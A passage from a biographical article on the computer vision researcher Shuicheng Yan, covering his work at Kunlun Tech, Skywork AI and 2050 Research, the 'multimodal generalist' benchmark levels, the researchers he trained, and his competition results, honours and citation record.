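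Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, tested whether a network needs to learn its spatial mixing or only needs to have some. They split each convolution of a ResNet into a spatial step and a 1×1 channel step, then froze one step at its random starting values and trained the other. Networks that learned only the channel step came close to full accuracy, while those that learned only the spatial step did far worse. When the frozen filters passed their input through unchanged, accuracy collapsed. Plain averaging filters also did clearly worse than varied random ones, so PoolFormer's success with averaging may not carry over to other designs. Both sets of experiments suggest that a network needs some spatial mixing, but that the mixer can be crude.

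The name has lasted. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, a paper from May 2026, still describes its networks as "MetaFormer-style".

### Kunlun Tech and 2050 Research

Yan joined the Chinese internet company Kunlun Tech in September 2023, according to Feng's (2024) stockbroker's report, *天工 AI 搜索*. He became co-chief executive of its AI subsidiary, Skywork AI, alongside Kunlun's founder, Zhou Yahui. He also became head of its research institute, 2050 Research. According to its *About Us* page, Kunlun's businesses include games, social media and the distribution of news and other content, and it earns 92% of its revenue abroad.

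Kunlun launched Skywork's first large language model in April 2023, before Yan arrived. It had set up a team to build such models in 2020, and it added an AI search engine in August 2023. Zhao reported in *Kunlun Tech to take over AI firm Singularity* that Kunlun developed the model with Singularity AI, a company in which it was buying a stake. Kunlun openly released another model, Skywork-13B, in October 2023, a month after Yan arrived. Skywork-13B was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), so most of the work was likely done before he joined.

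His part in the later models is harder to judge. LabIndex's *Skywork*, an unsigned directory entry, calls him the company's head of research but names Tianwen Wei as lead researcher for the first and largest stage of training language models. As co-chief executive, Yan shared responsibility for the subsidiary's releases, but that does not mean he designed them.

2050 Research was more clearly his. According to Kunlun Tech's *2050 RESEARCH*, its mission is to do basic research that supports the company's medium- and long-term work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to speed up AGI's arrival. It has two fields. The first, "Foundation Models 2.0", covers new general-purpose models, how to train and run them, and ways to explain what they do. The second is agents, programs that carry out tasks in software or, as robots, in the physical world.

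The institute also runs two doctoral programmes in Singapore, whose students are full-time employees working on projects agreed between the company and a university. One is open to all nationalities and places students at NUS or Nanyang Technological University. The other, a joint scheme with Singapore's Economic Development Board, takes only citizens and permanent residents and can also place them at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Both pay students 6,000 Singapore dollars a month and cover four years of tuition fees.

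Yan co-wrote two of the five papers that the institute features. One is about linking video with language. The other, *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2024), written with Wanqi Xue, Bo An and Zhongwen Xu, is about training a system on conflicting human judgements. In this kind of training, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which behaviour they would prefer. The system is then trained to score well with that model. If the people disagree, the model learns from contradictory data. Other people wrote the two featured papers whose keywords concern language models and agents, one on controlling computers and one on acting in simulated environments.

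### Leaving Kunlun

Yan had probably left the top post at Skywork by March 2026, but the date is uncertain. In *2026中关村论坛*, an article about a forum in Beijing that month, Li (2026) identified Zhou as Skywork's chairman and sole CEO and Cheng Yu, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, as Kunlun's chief scientist, but did not mention Yan. By July 2026 the National University of Singapore listed Yan as Distinguished Professor (Practice) in its School of Computing. Its profile mentions his former post at Sea but not Kunlun.

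LabIndex still listed him as co-chief executive in June 2026, but this is weak evidence against the other two sources because such pages are often out of date. Future Forum's *The Youth Council (Honorary)*, for example, still listed his posts at Sea in August 2026, almost three years after he had moved to Kunlun. The last dated report of him in the Skywork post is Feng's, from April 2024, so he could have left at any time in the following two years.

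### AGI and the "multimodal generalist"

At the 2017 panel in Beijing, Yan had advised companies to leave "strong AI" to universities until it had some visible success. Six years later he took charge of a company institute devoted to AGI. ChatGPT had provided such a success by then, so the two positions are compatible. The institute's mission is stated in the company's words, which are not necessarily his.

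Yan lists "e-AGI: efficient, executive, and evolving" as his first research interest on his NUS profile, without defining the terms. "Efficient" presumably refers to computing costs, "executive" to systems that act as well as answer, and "evolving" to systems that keep learning. He also lists computer vision and machine learning, but not AI safety or regulation.

A paper for the 2025 ICML machine learning conference sets out one possible route to AGI in more detail. Its first author, Hao Fei of NUS, presented it in the slides *On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, 2025), which list Yan second to last among the paper's many authors. The paper concerns multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. Fei argues that the field ranks these models by their scores on separate tasks, but that a better sign of intelligence is whether learning one thing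 helps with another. He calls this synergy. In 2017, Yan had also looked to systems that learn from several senses together.

In the strict sense, a model shows synergy between tasks A and B if learning them together makes it better at each than learning that one alone. Checking this for hundreds of tasks would mean training a great many versions of every model. The paper uses a substitute, which is to count it as synergy whenever a general model beats the best specialist, a program built for that one task. The resulting scale has five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars:

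| Level | Kind of model | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialist | The best specialist's result on a task |
| 2 | Generalist without synergy | The average over comprehension and generation tasks |
| 3 | Synergy between tasks | Only results that beat the best specialist |
| 4 | Synergy between comprehension and generation | The harmonic mean of the two scores |
| 5 | Synergy across all kinds of data, including language | Results that beat the best language specialists on language tasks |

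Comprehension tasks include describing a picture, and generation tasks include making one. If a model scores 80, 70 and 60 on three tasks and the best specialists score 75, 72 and 65, all three of the model's results count at Level 2, but only the 80 counts at Level 3. Level 4 uses a harmonic mean, which lowers the score when comprehension and generation are unbalanced. Scores of 30 for comprehension and 10 for generation have an ordinary average of 20 but a harmonic mean of 15, while scores of 40 and 0 have the same average but a harmonic mean of 0.

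To place models on the scale, the team built General-Bench, a collection of 702 tasks with 325,876 examples. Few general models beat the specialists on any task. Most could handle only one kind of data besides language, and they were better at comprehension than at generation. Synergy was strongest between images and video. Training on language improved results on other kinds of data, but training on other kinds of data did little or nothing for language, and no model reached Level 5. Fei concludes that these models' intelligence comes mostly from the language model at their core.

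The weakest part of the scheme is that it treats beating specialist models as a substitute for measuring synergy. A general model can beat a specialist because it is larger or has seen more data, without any transfer between tasks. It can also benefit from transfer and still lose, particularly since the specialists were trained on each task's own examples and the general models were not. Fei acknowledges that this comparison is unfair but considers it necessary. A model's level can also fall because somebody builds a better specialist, even if the model itself has not changed. The results cover models available by mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

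## Researchers he trained, and his honours

Yan founded his Singapore group in early 2008. It had 20 to 30 members when he made *Learning and Vision Research Group*, a set of slides from after the 2014 ImageNet competition. He judged members by citations of their papers, prizes in competitions, and use of their work by companies, and wrote in the slides that doing well at one of these was enough.

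### Students and colleagues

The table lists nine researchers who worked under or closely with him, in the group or at his companies. A dash means the person's post in 2026 is unknown.

| Researcher | Connection with Yan | Main work together | Post in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Lin | NUS doctorate, group member | Network In Network | Head of AMI Labs in Singapore |
| Jiashi Feng | NUS doctorate (2014), group member | Subspace segmentation | – (reportedly left ByteDance in August 2025) |
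| Canyi Lu | Group member | Subspace segmentation | – |
| Jian Dong | Group member by 2013 | ImageNet detection, 2014 | – |
| Luoqi Liu | Group member | Face analysis | – |
| Yunchao Wei | Group member by 2014 | Labelling photographs that show several objects | Adviser at Beijing Jiaotong University |
| Yunpeng Chen | At NUS in 2017 | Dual Path Networks | – |
| Li Yuan | NUS doctorate (2021), co-author | Tokens-to-Token ViT | Assistant professor, Peking University |
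| Weihao Yu | Intern at Sea AI Lab | MetaFormer | Assistant professor, Peking University |

It is harder to say whose doctorates Yan supervised. The evidence is clearest for Feng. Tech Buzz China (2026) calls Yan his mentor and reports that Feng succeeded him as head of the laboratory. Yan probably supervised Lin too, since he was the senior author of *Network In Network*, which Lin wrote while at NUS. Yan's slides list Lu, Dong, Liu and Wei as members, but do not distinguish students from visitors and postdoctoral researchers.

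Feng may have supervised much of the later students' work. Yan moved to industry at the end of 2015, and Feng was an assistant professor at NUS from January 2016 to January 2021, according to LLMpeople, a directory of AI researchers. Chen and Yuan were both students during those years. Yu's supervisor was more likely Xinchao Wang, the last author of three of the five papers featured in Peking University's *Yu Weihao*.

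Feng and Lu worked on a problem that occupied the group before deep learning. Photographs of one face under changing light lie close to a subspace, a flat region with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A mixed pile of photographs of several people therefore lies near several subspaces, and the task is to sort the pile without labels. Make each photograph a column of a matrix $X$ and build it as a weighted sum of photographs in the pile:

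$$\min_Z f(Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = XZ$$

Column $j$ of $Z$ holds the weights used to build photograph $j$, and $f$ penalises unwanted choices of weights. Suppose photographs 1 to 3 show one person and 4 to 6 show another. In the ideal $Z$, each photograph is built only from photographs of the same person, so the non-zero weights form two 3-by-3 blocks along the diagonal, one for each person.

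In 2012 Lu and co-authors gave general conditions under which a penalty produces such blocks, and showed that many known penalties meet those conditions. The result assumes independent subspaces, meaning that no point in one subspace is a combination of points from the others. Real photographs are too noisy to meet this assumption exactly. In 2014 Feng and co-authors made the block structure a hard constraint, using the graph Laplacian that also appears in Yan's graph embedding. The Laplacian has exactly as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has separate parts, so requiring two zero eigenvalues splits the six photographs into two groups.

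Wei worked with Lin and Dong on recognising several objects in one photograph. Their system proposed many regions of the image, ran the same convolutional network on each, and kept the highest score for each label. A photograph of a dog beside a sheep could receive both labels, and nobody had to draw boxes around the objects in the training images. Combined with the group's older system, it raised the score on the PASCAL VOC 2012 classification test from 82.2% to 92.3%.

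### Who followed him into industry

At least three members of the Singapore group went to Qihoo 360: Dong, who had competed for NUS in 2013 and 2014, and Yan's *Network In Network* co-authors, Min Lin and Qiang Chen. Chen was at IBM Research in Australia in 2014, before he joined Qihoo.

Lin's dates are unclear. French Tech Journal's *Min Lin* places Lin at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, from 2015 to 2018, which leaves no time for Qihoo 360 unless the two posts overlapped. It then places Lin at Sea from 2018 to 2024. If that is right, Lin was there before Yan, who probably arrived in 2021. At Sea AI Lab, Lin was the last author of Sailor2, a family of language models for South-East Asian languages. Lin now works at AMI Labs, the AI researcher Yann LeCun's start-up, which raised US$1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Sea, according to EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3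 billion for startup*.

Yunpeng Chen went from NUS to Yitu, though it is unclear whether he arrived before or after Yan. Hao Fei, who presented the "multimodal generalist" paper, writes on his page that he worked at both Sea AI Lab and Skywork AI before moving to Oxford, but he gives no dates for either post. There is no sign that he was Yan's student.

Feng left the university for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, where he led research on visual foundation models. Tech Buzz China reports that he left ByteDance in August 2025. LLMpeople still lists him there, but its source is his profile on the peer-review site OpenReview, which may be out of date.

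Two of the youngest researchers in the table now teach at the Shenzhen campus of Peking University, where Yan studied. The university's *Yuan Li* credits Yuan with the Open-Sora Plan, an open-source video generation project. Wei's post is less certain. Xiao Yu, who began a doctorate at Beijing Jiaotong University in 2026, names Wei as an adviser, along with Xiaojie Jin, who co-wrote *Dual Path Networks*. Yu, Wei and Jin have written a survey of "vision world models" with Yan.

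### The ten competition places

NUS credits Yan's team with ten "first-place or honorable-mention accolades" in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, without listing them. These are the results that can be matched to a year and a task:

| Year | Competition | Task | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | PASCAL VOC | Classification | 1st |
| 2013 | ImageNet | Classification | 2nd |
| 2014 | ImageNet | Detection, supplied data only | 1st |
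| 2017 | ImageNet | Localisation | 1st |
| 2017 | ImageNet | Detection | 2nd |
| 2017 | ImageNet | Detection in video | 2nd |
| 2017 | ImageNet | Detection and tracking in video | 2nd |
| 2017 | ImageNet | Classification | 3rd |

The table is incomplete for PASCAL VOC, where Yan's slides claim four wins and one second prize. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by the competition's organisers Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, lists five tasks, so a team could win more than once in a year. Only one of the four wins, for classification in 2012, can be confirmed. The team called its 2012 system a winning solution in its later ImageNet entries, and Everingham and colleagues single out the NUS classification entry in their statistical comparison.

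The group's second-place entry in 2013 combined older and newer methods. Its convolutional networks alone had an error of 15.0%, and an extended version of its PASCAL VOC system, which did not use deep learning, had 22.4%. A weighted sum of the two lowered the error to 14.0%. The team then corrected each prediction using the true labels of training images on which its models had given similar answers. With some retraining, this reduced the error to 12.95%, according to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013). The winner, Clarifai, had an error of 11.7% using only the supplied data and 11.2% with extra data.

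Yan's slides do not mention that the 2014 win was in one of two ImageNet detection contests. NUS won the contest for teams that used only the supplied training data, beating five other teams with an average precision of 37.2% and the best result in 106 of the 200 categories. In the other contest, for teams that added more data, GoogLeNet reached 43.9%, and two other teams also passed 40%. Much of the additional data came from ImageNet's own classification task. In the NUS team's own tests, a single Network In Network model scored 35.6%, and everything else in the entry added less than two points.

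Any breakdown of the total of ten is guesswork. Yan's slides give seven prizes up to 2014: the five from PASCAL VOC, the second place of 2013 and the win of 2014. Adding the localisation win of 2017 and the second places in detection and video detection would make ten, including six wins. But this count leaves out the team's first place in localisation with extra data and the second place in tracking, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017) list separately in *Improving Context Modeling for Video Object Detection and Tracking*.

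An IT World Canada biography from after the 2017 competition seems to give the total as eight, though its machine-translated wording is garbled. YITU Technology gave the total as ten in July 2019. Both competitions had ended by 2017, so if the earlier figure really was eight, someone had changed how the total was counted. The term "winner" was also used loosely. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), the programme of the final workshop, listed the NUS team's second-placed video system among the "winning entries".

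### Best papers and fellowships

ACM Multimedia is a leading conference on images, video and sound. According to NUS, Yan's team has won six prizes there: three for the best paper, two for the best paper by a student and one for the best demonstration. NUS calls this a "grand slam" because it covers all three kinds. His slides list "best paper/demo awards" in 2012 and 2013 but don't show which award was won in which year. The evidence for the other awards, and for the broader claim of more than ten best paper and best student paper awards across all conferences, comes from his biographies, which don't include years or paper titles.

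YITU Technology also lists the Singapore National Academy of Science's 2011 Young Scientist Award. The IT World Canada biography includes the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese government scheme to recruit scientists from abroad, but his later biographies do not mention it.

Yan is a fellow of five bodies. None of his biographies gives a year or a citation for any of the fellowships, though comparing them narrows the dates:

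- **IEEE**, the engineers' association, and **IAPR**, the International Association for Pattern Recognition: by July 2019, and probably by 2018
- **ACM**, the Association for Computing Machinery: after July 2019, when YITU still gave his rank as Distinguished Scientist, a lower grade
- **AAAI**, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the **Singapore Academy of Engineering**: probably also after July 2019, since YITU did not list them

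All five appear in a Future Forum biography that describes him as Sea's chief scientist, so he probably had them by the time he joined Kunlun in September 2023.

### Citations

The same biographies record how his citation figures grew. The annual Highly Cited Researchers list includes people with several papers among the most cited 1% for their field and year of publication.

| Biography | Papers | Citations | h-index | Years on the Highly Cited list |
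|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT World Canada, 2017 or 2018 | nearly 500 | 30,000 | 75 | 3 |
| YITU Technology, July 2019 | over 600 | over 40,000 | 98 | 4 |
| Future Forum, late 2021 or after | over 600 | – | over 130 | 7 |
| NUS, 2026 | – | – | – | 10 |

Future Forum's biography gives seven years, 2014 to 2016 and 2018 to 2021. If those years are complete up to 2021, NUS's count of ten implies that he also made three of the four lists from 2022 to 2025.

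A researcher's h-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ of their papers have at least $h$ citations each. Someone with five papers cited 900, 40, 5, 4 and 1 times has an h-index of 4. If the first paper had 9 citations instead of 900, the h-index would be the same. The h-index therefore depends mainly on how many well-cited papers a researcher has, and a single very influential one, such as *Network In Network*, can raise it by at most 1.

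It also gives every author full credit. The MetaFormer paper has eight authors, and each citation of it counts once for Weihao Yu, then an intern, and once for Yan. Between the first two biographies in the table, Yan's total rose by more than 100 papers in at most two years, or about one a week, while he held senior posts in industry. Nobody could do the research for a paper a week alone. The figures are good evidence that the people around Yan produced a great deal of work that others used, and that he kept finding such people for more than a decade. They are weak evidence of his own share in any one paper. The 2007 graph embedding paper is better evidence of that, because he was its first author and wrote it before he had a group.
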